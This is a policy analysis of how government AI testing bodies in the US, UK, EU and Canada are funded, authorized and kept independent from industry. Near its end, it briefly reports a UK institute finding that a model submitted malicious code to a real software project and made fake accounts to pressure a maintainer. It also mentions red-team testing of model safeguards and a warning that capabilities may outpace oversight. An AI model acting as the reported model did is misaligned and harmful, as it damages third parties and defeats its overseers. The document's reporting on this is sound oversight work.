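In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the center. The signers included universities, AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software industry trade association. No leading AI developer signed in its own name. The yearly vote gives the center's supporters a regular chance to ask for more money.

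### What 72 days of stopgap money buys

The current continuing resolution runs for 72 days, from October 1 to December 11, 2026. At a yearly rate of $10 million, the center's share for that period is about $1.97 million. At the requested rate of $27 million, it would be $5.33 million. The difference of about $3.35 million is close to the $3.7 million in salaries that NIST expects to pay the new staff in their first year. If Congress passes another stopgap that lasts through February, the difference will grow to about $7 million.

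These figures are the center's proportional share. The CR sets a rate for NIST's research account as a whole, so it doesn't cap the center at $1.97 million. At last year's level, the laboratory part of that account comes to about $166 million for the 72 days. NIST could use 3.2% of that money to fund the center at the full requested rate and slow down other work. The ban on new starts would not obviously prevent this, since the center also tested models last year.

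A cautious manager probably wouldn't do it. The White House budget office normally releases money under a continuing resolution (CR) in proportion to the days covered, and NIST may have to tell the appropriations committees if it shifts funds. Above all, NIST doesn't know its final total. If the House figure becomes law, the laboratories will have about $118 million less than last year, and anything NIST spends early will leave less for the remaining months. Hiring is the riskiest commitment, because NIST would have to keep paying permanent employees long after the CR ends.

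NIST's request already allowed for slow hiring. It assumed that the 34 new posts would be empty for an average of a quarter of the first year, making them equivalent to 25 full-time staff. Most of the technical jobs pay between $143,913 and $169,279, well below what a leading AI company pays. Recruiters will struggle to fill the posts on schedule if they must also tell candidates that the jobs depend on a bill Congress has not passed.

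Staff pay and benefits account for only about a third of the $16 million increase. The rest would go mainly to research contracts, other services, equipment and utilities. Annual funding also complicates these purchases, because an evaluation of a new model is most useful in the weeks around its release, and the center cannot postpone it until Congress settles the budget.

### Money left over, and the shutdown

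NIST had $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, about three-quarters of it, so a shortage of money was not always the problem. NIST's quantum and biotechnology programs committed 97% and 98% of theirs. All three programs operated under the same full-year continuing resolution and federal hiring freeze, and the ratio of staff time to posts was about 83% in each, so these pressures don't explain why AI lagged. One difference is that the AI program's best-known unit, the center, lost its director, its name and much of its mission during the year. That may be the cause, but the spending figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and the center is only about a fifth of it.

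NIST's research account carried $81.0 million in unspent money from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026. NIST planned to use some of it to commit $70.0 million to AI in 2026, against a new appropriation of $56.0 million. Because its money can carry over, the center is better protected than most bodies on a yearly vote from a pocket rescission, which works only on money that is about to expire. This matters now because the current continuing resolution does not restrict pocket rescissions. Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) notes that Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, regretted the omission.

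Agencies may also legally keep spending leftover money during a shutdown, but in the one that began on October 1, 2025, the Commerce Department sent most of its employees home. NIST's accounts for the year don't separate the center's lost time from the rest of the agency's. If all of the center's work stopped for the 43 days, it lost about 12% of a year, or $1.2 million worth of testing at $10 million a year. Furloughed employees later received back pay, so the government saved little from the lost work.

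Neither of the 2026 funding lapses affected the center, because the Commerce Department already had its full-year appropriation. But the money was not available as soon as the president signed the bill. The budget calendar that Gates and Szakal presented in March 2026 includes a further stage in which the executive branch reviews NIST's spending plan.

### Changes that needed no vote

The executive branch made the biggest changes at the center, and none of them needed a vote in Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the new body would support American innovation while checking that commercial AI systems were secure. The department told the center to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks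 and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign models, and to resist foreign rules that the department considered burdensome.

By March 2026 the center presented itself differently. A briefing by NIST (2026) lists its five focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, building support abroad for American AI, tracking competition with China, securing the deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. None of them includes the word "safety". Under these headings, the center still assessed models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and it led a task force on the subject with the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and others.

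House appropriators had meanwhile asked NIST to keep developing voluntary standards for AI alignment and safety, and to stress the importance of testing models before release. Their request did not restore the old mission, and the Senate committee used the new name in its report without objecting. Congress and the White House did agree about China. The House list of tasks closely resembles the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to evaluate Chinese models. Both overseers therefore wanted the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so those reports are not evidence of which one it follows more closely.

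New limits on what the center can publish followed in June 2026. They are hard to reconcile with the budget request the administration had sent to Congress two months earlier, which measured what the extra $16 million would achieve only by the number of published evaluation reports on advanced models. NIST expected to publish eight reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. An administration can have good reasons to keep a finding private, particularly one that explains how to misuse a model, but limits on publishing also make it harder for Congress to see what its money has bought.

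The center then lost its director in July 2026. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's staff answer informally to the White House. Formally, they answer to the head of NIST, a presidential appointee who requires Senate confirmation and reports to the commerce secretary. The Senate confirmed the current head, Arvind Raman, on May 18. But the center appears on neither of the two organization charts in NIST's budget submission. NIST notified the appropriations subcommittees when it reorganized its semiconductor offices in April 2026, but an informal reporting line to the White House doesn't change an organization chart and would not normally trigger such a notice.

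Congress had one obvious chance in 2026 to ask who was directing the center, at the House Science Committee's July 22 hearing on the fiscal 2027 research request. The only scheduled witness was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, so members could question the White House about the center's money and priorities but could not question the people who run the tests.

### What a secure budget would have prevented

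With a standing appropriation, the center would have known its full-year budget every October 1, instead of waiting until March in two years and January in another. It could also have kept its staff at work through the 2025 shutdown if the budget office had released the funds.

Mandatory funding would not have stopped the renaming, because the Commerce Department set up the center on its own authority and could change it the same way. A law that supplied money for a stated purpose would have limited the department somewhat. But the new mission still includes testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, so it would fit almost any purpose Congress was likely to have written in 2023. To prevent the change, Congress would have had to define the center's duties in detail, which might have made it harder for the center to take up new risks as they appeared.

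The events of 2026 had even less to do with the budget. Guaranteed funding doesn't keep a director in office, prevent White House staff from telephoning the center's managers or oblige an agency to publish its findings. Only specific legal duties and protections could do those things. The House Science Committee has advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

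A standing budget could have strengthened the White House's hold over the center, since Congress would have lost its yearly chance to attach conditions. So far, that loss looks small. Appropriators used the fiscal 2026 bill to set tasks and did not try to undo the changes of 2025. They have not yet completed a bill that could respond to the changes of 2026, so the delays that hold up the center's money also hold up Congress's chance to object.

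The system did respond to an election, as defenders of the yearly vote can fairly say, but mostly through the president's control of the department. Within two years of the new president's election, the center had a different name and a different emphasis, and the president had requested more than twice the money for it. Congress, however, provided "up to $10 million" in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. The prediction that yearly budgets move further in both directions has not yet come true here, mainly because Congress has not passed the increase the president wants.

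### Access on the companies' terms

The center can't test a model properly without help from the company that made it. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release. NIST's March 2026 briefing lists three memorandums of understanding with leading AI developers but doesn't name the companies. Companies usually sign such memorandums voluntarily, and either side can withdraw.

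According to the briefing, the companies give the center privileged access to their models and waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break through the safeguards. The center shares its results with the companies confidentially, which helps them improve the safeguards and helps the center improve its methods. A company learns about a weakness before criminals do, and the government learns what to expect. But the company provides the model, permits the test and receives the results, while the public may learn nothing about it.

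Industry could capture the center through its access to models, without anyone mentioning money. If the center harshly criticized a partner in public, the partner could send its next model later, allow fewer days for testing or withdraw altogether. The center's managers don't need to be threatened to understand this. The center had only three such partners in March 2026, so losing any one of them would have mattered.

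The center's publications are consistent with that worry but don't prove it. The only evaluations of particular models that the briefing names are two on DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center can test them without permission and has no partnership to lose. But the AI Action Plan also asked for that work, and political direction would produce the same pattern as fear of offending American partners. The eight reports planned for 2027 would provide a stronger test if the center publishes them, since the budget request includes testing of both American and foreign systems. They would show whether the center reports serious faults in a partner's model.

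The center also depends on outsiders for its tools. Other agreements, with partners including Scale AI and research groups such as METR and RAND, give it private benchmarks and proprietary data. Scale sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own advanced models, owns 49% of it. At the end of the briefing, NIST asked its outside advisers how it could speed up both partnerships and the recruitment of talented AI researchers. The same few companies can supply much of the help and talent the center needs, and they can later hire its staff at higher pay.

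With a budget of $27 million, the center could pay for more engineers and computing power, build its own tests instead of borrowing them, and examine more of the models that anyone can download. It would still need developers' permission to test a closed model before release under any form of funding, unless Congress required them to give it access.

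## Bills that would put the US center into law, and the money they promise

No law establishes the US center, so the Commerce Department could close it at any time. Members of the House spent much of 2026 trying to change that through bills and drafts. These include figures as high as $100 million a year, ten times the center's current funding, but almost none of that is money the center could spend.

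### Authorized is not funded

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would "appropriate" $100 million for the center. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* gave a three-year total, writing that the law "would allocate $300 million." FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, correctly described the money as "authorized."

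A clause that authorizes funding reads "there are authorized to be appropriated," followed by a sum. A clause that supplies money reads "there is appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated." Under the first kind, the Treasury cannot pay out any money until the appropriations committees act, and they work within a fixed total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for everything in the bill, in line with the committee's allocation. Authorizing $100 million for the center would not raise that total.

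The gap between authorized and appropriated money can be very wide. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. Money can also come without any authorization, as it has for the center since 2024 under NIST's general powers. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's backers mentions seeking extra money for the center separately, through the fiscal 2027 appropriations process.

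### The Science Committee's bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, which Obernolte also sponsors, has advanced the furthest. It would establish the center inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. That is double the current figure but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. An authorization can limit a budget as well as suggest one, because House rules let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized level, though the House often waives those rules.

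At the committee's meeting on June 25, 2026, Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient," Roll Call reported, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Chairman Babin suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right sum might be higher than the amendments proposed. But he did not want the number to endanger the bill, and promised to settle it later.

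The House Science Committee's record of the meeting shows that members still added work by voice vote: standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. They then approved the bill 29 to 0, leaving the $20 million unchanged. I suspect the vote was unanimous partly because the bill spends nothing, since taking even $20 million from another program would have drawn opposition.

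Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, on hiring. The bill would allow the commerce secretary to appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and to pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. That maximum is far above the top pay for most of NIST's planned technical jobs, so it would help with recruitment. The limit of 15 covers only these appointments, and the secretary could hire any number of ordinary staff. Fifteen experts at maximum pay would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, more than a fifth of the authorized sum and nearly half of what the center has now.

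The bill leaves open where the center should sit. It allows, but does not require, the secretary to study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it an agency in its own right, and to recommend new powers and funding levels. If the secretary does the study, Congress must receive it within 30 days.

The center's legal basis would also expire five years after enactment, although the authorization covers six fiscal years. If the bill became law in early 2027, the legal basis would lapse a few months into the last year of suggested funding.

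Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The June draft and the July bill

The Obernolte-Trahan draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Besides testing, that money would have to cover taking in safety reports from developers and licensing the private auditors who check them.

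A more important clause would let the center's director charge fees to those auditors and to large developers, and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation." This is the only mandatory funding in the three texts Obernolte sponsored. The fees could cover the cost of nearly everything the center does, so in principle it could survive a year without appropriations.

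In practice the protection would be weaker. The director "may" charge fees but need not, and the commerce secretary picks the director. The center would have to set the fees through a formal rule, which the companies could comment on, and would need other money to write that rule. Fees could not exceed costs, which would prevent overcharging but also keep the center from building a reserve. The whole section would expire after three years, perhaps soon after the first payments arrived.

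On July 23, 2026, the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of the center, in charge of the reports and the licensing. It authorizes no money. The only fee it sets is an annual registration fee for large developers, which would cover the cost of registration. The bill does not let the department spend the fee, so under general budget law the money would go to the Treasury.

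The July bill does deal with access, which funding alone cannot secure. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor and open their records, systems and staff to it. Because the developer pays the auditor, the risk of capture moves from the government tester to the private one. The bill's safeguards against this are conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing a license, and a yearly GAO report on the auditors' independence.

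HB9925 is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). In late August a cosponsor was still pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

| Text | Authorized sum | Fees | Money without a yearly vote | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | None | None | Approved in committee; no floor vote by mid-September |
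| Great American AI Act | $100m a year, 2027–2029 | On auditors and large developers | Yes, from the fees | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Registration fee on large developers | None | In committee, early September |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. A cabinet department would have a secretary to argue for its budget inside the White House, which the center lacks. But unless the law creating the department also appropriated money or let it keep fees, its testers would still depend on annual appropriations. Fees would be an awkward source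 of money, because the bill would halt much of the activity that a regulator could charge for.

### What a law protects without money

The Science Committee's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would stop a commerce secretary from renaming the center or rewriting its mission alone, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. The center would gain that protection even if appropriators changed nothing. The bill orders the director to evaluate American and foreign systems and to set up a process for testing cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It keeps the center inside NIST, gives the director a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget and goals.

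Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by statute are safer from closure, which suggests that putting the center into law matters. But their sample left out agencies meant to be temporary, and this bill has an expiry date.

The bill would leave more unprotected than it protects. Appropriators could provide just $2 million and leave every duty in place. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so removing one would be as easy as it was in July 2026. The center would not have to publish its evaluations. Anything a developer shared would stay secret unless the developer consented, and no government could use it to regulate that developer. Companies would still decide whether to submit a model, and the center would have to consult developers before publishing any standard. Some of these terms may be needed to get companies to cooperate, but they would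 turn habits of the current center into law, so a bolder director could not change them.

### How Congress would enact mandatory money

To give the center a standing budget, Congress would replace "authorized to be appropriated" with "appropriated" in the bill. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what legislation will cost, treats an authorization as spending that depends on later votes and does not count it against the bill. It counts a direct appropriation immediately, usually as a ten-year total, so $20 million a year becomes $200 million and $100 million a year becomes $1 billion.

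The sponsors then have to offset the cost. Under the "cut-as-you-go" rule in force in the House in 2026, a bill that raises mandatory spending must cut other mandatory spending by as much. The Senate has its own rule against adding to the deficit, which 60 senators can waive. A separate law, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, keeps a running tally of new tax and mandatory spending laws and calls for automatic cuts if they add to the deficit overall. Congress has always blocked those cuts before they took effect, and $20 million would add very little to the tally. The House rule is the harder obstacle for a small office because the sponsors have to choose another program to cut.

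A center funded by compulsory fees on the companies could still break the House's cut-as-you-go rule, even if it added nothing to the deficit. Budget scorekeepers may count those fees as revenue instead of as negative spending, and the rule gives no credit for revenue. The House can waive its rules, and the House that meets in January 2027 will adopt new ones.

The other route is reconciliation, a special procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. Congress must first adopt a budget resolution that tells particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can then object to "extraneous" provisions, and it takes 60 votes to keep them. A provision is extraneous if it has no effect on the budget, if its budget effect is merely incidental to a policy change,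 or if it would add to the deficit after the period the bill covers.

Under that rule, the center could get money but lose most of the codification, because a name, a list of duties or a right to publish does not change spending. A permanent appropriation would also be vulnerable unless savings covered the later years, so the money would probably come as a lump sum or expire within a decade. Conditions tied closely to the money have a better chance of surviving. In 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, allowed a pause on state AI laws after its drafters tied it to federal broadband funds, but senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

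Congress has already funded AI this way, in the reconciliation law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The law gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models for science and engineering, and the Pentagon several sums for AI in weapons, shipbuilding and cyber operations. The item closest to evaluation was $124 million for the AI capabilities of the office that oversees the military's test ranges. The law gave no money to the center or to any other civilian body that tests commercial models for danger.

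### The CHIPS Act, a trial in the same department

Besides authorizations that Congress later ignored, the CHIPS and Science Act gave the Commerce Department guaranteed money. It appropriated $50 billion for semiconductors, including $11 billion for research. The research money came in yearly installments of $5 billion, $2 billion, $1.3 billion, $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion for fiscal 2022 through 2026. The full $50 billion needed no new vote and stayed available until spent. Congress designated it as emergency spending, so it needed no offsets.

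The protection held against Congress. In a speech to both houses in March 2025, President Trump called the law "a horrible, horrible thing" and urged them to get rid of it, but they did not.

The money was much less secure inside the Commerce Department. The law told the commerce secretary to set up a national semiconductor technology center as a partnership with industry but did not say who should run it. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a new nonprofit created to run the center, and completed an award to it of up to $6.3 billion in January 2025, days before leaving office. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the arrangement was illegal because officials had created a private body to do government work without Congress's permission. He moved to take back up to $7.4 billion and put NIST in charge. Natcast laid off most of its staff within weeks.

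The department kept the money but changed its purpose. In December 2025 it signed a letter of intent to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for a government stake in the company. Congress had funded the research program five years in advance, but the program lost its operator and its investment policy changed without a vote in either chamber.

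Natcast is an imperfect comparison for the center because it was a private contractor that the statute did not name, and the legal objection to it may have been sound. A center that Congress had both named and funded could not have lost its money by the same argument. Still, the secretary who redirected the chip research also renamed the center, and guaranteed money did little to restrain him. A standing appropriation for AI testing would need to name the center as the recipient and specify what the money must buy. It would also need to be in a bill that could get 60 votes in the Senate, because the Byrd rule would put much of that language at risk in a reconciliation bill.

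## The UK AI Security Institute and its four-year budget

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the US center's budget, and ministers have published its planned budget through March 2030. By law, its funding still depends on a yearly vote, and ministers can revise the long-term plan. This makes its funding less secure than supporters of insulated agencies want.

### How Britain sets a budget

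Every few years the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, holds a Spending Review, which sets each department's spending limits for several years ahead. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. The June 2025 review fixed the department's day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and its investment budgets up to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2026). Research counts as investment, so the institute's budget figures run a year further than the department's day-to-day ones. But a Spending Review is a government decision, not a law, and a later review can replace it. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules the next review for 2027.

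Each year, departments ask Parliament for legal authority to spend by submitting Estimates. The Main Estimate comes in the spring, and a Supplementary Estimate adjusts it near the end of the financial year, which runs from April to March. MPs may reduce an Estimate but almost never do, because the government normally has a majority in the Commons. A government that could not get the Commons to approve its spending would be expected to resign or call an election, so Britain does not have government shutdowns.

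MPs vote on large totals. DSIT asked for £15.2 billion of investment money for 2026/27, of which the institute's £60 million was about 0.4%. The memorandum gives the institute's figure only as background and says that the table containing it "does not represent a firm spending commitment." Ministers can move money within the total, but a department needs permission to take money from budgets the Treasury has ring-fenced. The institute is not on DSIT's list of ring-fenced budgets.

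The UK divides public spending into Departmental Expenditure Limits, which the Treasury fixes in advance, and Annually Managed Expenditure, which covers costs that are harder to predict, such as pensions and benefits. These categories do not match the American discretionary and mandatory ones, because they depend on how far the Treasury thinks it can control the cost rather than on which law supplies the money. Parliament votes on both kinds of spending in DSIT's Estimate. The Treasury can also reclassify an item, as it did when it moved depreciation out of the departmental limits for 2026/27.

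The closest British equivalent to mandatory funding is a small group of payments, including judges' salaries and interest on the national debt, that permanent laws charge directly to the government's main account. The institute is not funded this way. In American terms, its funding is discretionary, with a multiyear forecast.

### From £100 million to £60 million a year

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers set up the institute as a unit within DSIT, without an act of Parliament, and promised to maintain its 2024/25 funding level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

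The published accounts don't show how much of the £100 million the institute spent each year. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* records no research spending for it in 2024/25, on the ground that it "was established at the start of 2025-26." By then it had been running for 17 months, so the entry probably means it had no separate budget line before 2025-26.

DSIT allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and raised that to £69 million during the year. The Spending Review gave the Institute £240 million for the next four years, which DSIT's October 2025 plan divided into £60 million a year (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money is "to maintain current operations."

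The plan amounted to a cut of 9.1%, from £66 million to £60 million, or 13% from the final £69 million. Inflation then reduces what a flat sum can buy. The table is based on an assumed inflation rate of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target.

| Year | Planned budget | Value in 2025/26 prices | Below the £66m of 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | 10.9% |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | 12.6% |
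| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | 14.3% |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | 16.0% |

With 3% inflation, the last figure would be 19%. The same plan more than doubled the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT also said it would look for chances to give that agency more.

The institute's flat budget lasted less than a year. On October 24, 2026, ahead of the Budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

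HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't say which years the £120 million covers. If the institute gets it over the last three years of the plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If the money is spread over ten years, it would add only £12 million a year, taking the budget just above its 2025/26 level.

The prediction that a secure budget stays near its original figure fits Britain poorly. The prime minister and the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, usually control the Commons, so nobody outside the government could have blocked the increase or easily blocked a cut.

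### What the plan bought

The main benefit was predictability. The institute began its financial year in April 2026 with a known budget, while the US center has spent the start of each year waiting for Congress. Managers could offer a researcher a multi-year post, or start a project that would not produce results until 2028, and reasonably expect to be able to pay for it.

The plan's effect on any particular hire or grant is harder to show. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October 2026 speech, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, but it had recruited many of them before the Spending Review. Its £5 million Challenge Fund also came earlier, in March 2025. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025) describes grants of up to £200,000 per project for researchers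 around the world to study problems such as misuse and human oversight of AI. The institute's early growth therefore owed more to the taskforce's money and to ministers' enthusiasm than to the four-year plan.

The institute has also outlasted Sunak's Conservative government, which created it, and has continued under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset" when he appeared before senior MPs on November 30, 2026, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute has had no founding statute, and support from both main parties seems to have protected it better than any document did.

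### What it did not prevent

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. According to Improve the News' *UK*, a news digest, supporters argued that security had always been a key part of the institute's work. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on the social effects of AI, objected to dropping bias, which already affects people assessed by automated systems.

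The renaming came four months before the Spending Review, so it did not test the four-year plan, but it did show that the institute's funding and remit could change separately. DSIT called the £66 million "continued investment" in its allocation for the following year, although ministers had just narrowed the institute's purpose. They could do so without a vote because no law defined its duties. Kyle had said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make the institute an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers, but it still has no statute.

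The July 2026 move was a fairer test. Burnham broke up DSIT and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI Taskforce, close to the prime minister, to lead AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. On the same day, members of the House of Lords pressed ministers about what would happen to AI and science funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

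Parliament will probably approve the transfer of the money long after the staff have moved. When DSIT took over a group of cybersecurity officials from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, their budget followed in the Supplementary Estimate near the end of the year. In the United States, the president could not normally move an office and its appropriation between departments without Congress's agreement.

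The new position gives the institute a direct line to the prime minister and brings it closer to people whose job is to promote AI. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two roles could help warnings reach government faster, but they could also make it awkward for the institute to publish a finding that embarrasses the taskforce.

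So far there is no public sign that ministers have softened the institute's findings. On November 29 it wrote to Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," while stressing that this was highly uncertain. It added that current safety methods have "significant limitations," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs and promised to publish it. But he was already preparing to make AI the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency, so the warning suited him. A letter that contradicted government policy would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

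### The companies' money and their models

Companies contribute to the institute's research grants. Its largest program, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under human control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers when it opened in July 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of a fund that had by then grown to £27 million. Microsoft also joined.

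These contributions are small compared with the institute's own budget, and they pay outside researchers rather than its testers, so losing them would not close a testing team. A subtler risk is that the sponsors might influence which questions seem worth funding, especially if the institute comes to rely on them for the next round of grants.

The AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body that the government announced along with the £120 million, depends far more on company support than the institute does. It will receive £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits presumably cost the companies much less than their face value. The lab will use the models to detect biological threats, not to judge the models' safety, so the conflict of interest is weaker than it would be at the institute. But the government will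 still be accepting a large gift from two companies whose products it tests.

The institute depends more on access to models than on its funding. Companies let it test their systems voluntarily, and it has no legal power to require them to. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given it access to models before release, although they had publicly supported government testing. Access improved later that year, when the institute and the US center published joint tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models. As with the US center, companies will still decide whether to grant access even if the institute's budget grows.

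*Guardrails for growth*, which the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on November 18, 2026, lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British protection. The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company. Burnham proposed that independent experts check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Embedded experts would see far more, but they would depend on the company's cooperation every day.

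The institute has several safeguards against industry capture, most of them general rules of the British civil service. Its civil servants must act impartially and declare their financial interests, and some need approval to take outside jobs after they leave. Taxpayers cover its running costs, so it doesn't depend on developers to pay its staff. Parliamentary committees can call its officials to give evidence in public, as they did in October 2026, when MPs also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute.

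The institute's publications offer some evidence that it will report a partner's faults. In October 2026 it released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which describes a July test where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute could hardly have kept quiet, because it had run the test with internet access on and also had its own conduct to explain. Still, it published a detailed account of bad behaviour by a model from one of its most important partners.

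### The EU AI Office and Canada's institute

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and takes its duties from the AI Act, so it has the legal basis and the powers over developers that the British institute lacks. A seven-year financial framework, currently for 2021 to 2027, caps EU spending by broad category, and the European Parliament and member governments agree a budget each year within those caps. If they miss the deadline, the EU can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. If a new framework is late, the last year's caps carry over. The office is therefore safe from a sudden shutdown, but the framework does not guarantee it any particular sum, and the office must compete for money and posts within the Commission.

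Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. As in Britain, the multiyear figure is a government commitment, and Parliament still votes on the money annually. After the five years, the government then in office will have to decide whether to renew the funding.

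## Two small technical bodies that lived on a yearly vote

The British and American AI bodies are three years old, too young to show how decades of annual votes affect a small expert office. Two other American bodies have longer records. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for Congress until appropriators closed it in 1995. The Chemical Safety Board has investigated industrial accidents since 1998, and President Trump has asked Congress to close it six times. Both consisted mainly of technical experts, had no power to fine a company or ban a product, and needed new money every year.

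### Congress's own experts

Congress created OTA in 1972. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces the idea partly to worry about technology's harm to the environment, but concludes that Congress mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. Congress then kept such tight control that OTA mostly answered requests and rarely looked for dangers on its own.

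A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, appointed OTA's director and approved each study. Most requests came from committee chairmen. A typical study took 18 to 24 months and ended in a book-length report that laid out options without recommending one. *Science and Congress* (Keiper 2005) gives examples of reports that influenced Congress. In 1983 OTA found no scientific basis for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress restricted their use by employers. A 1994 report on new computers for the Social Security Administration helped Congress save several hundred million dollars.

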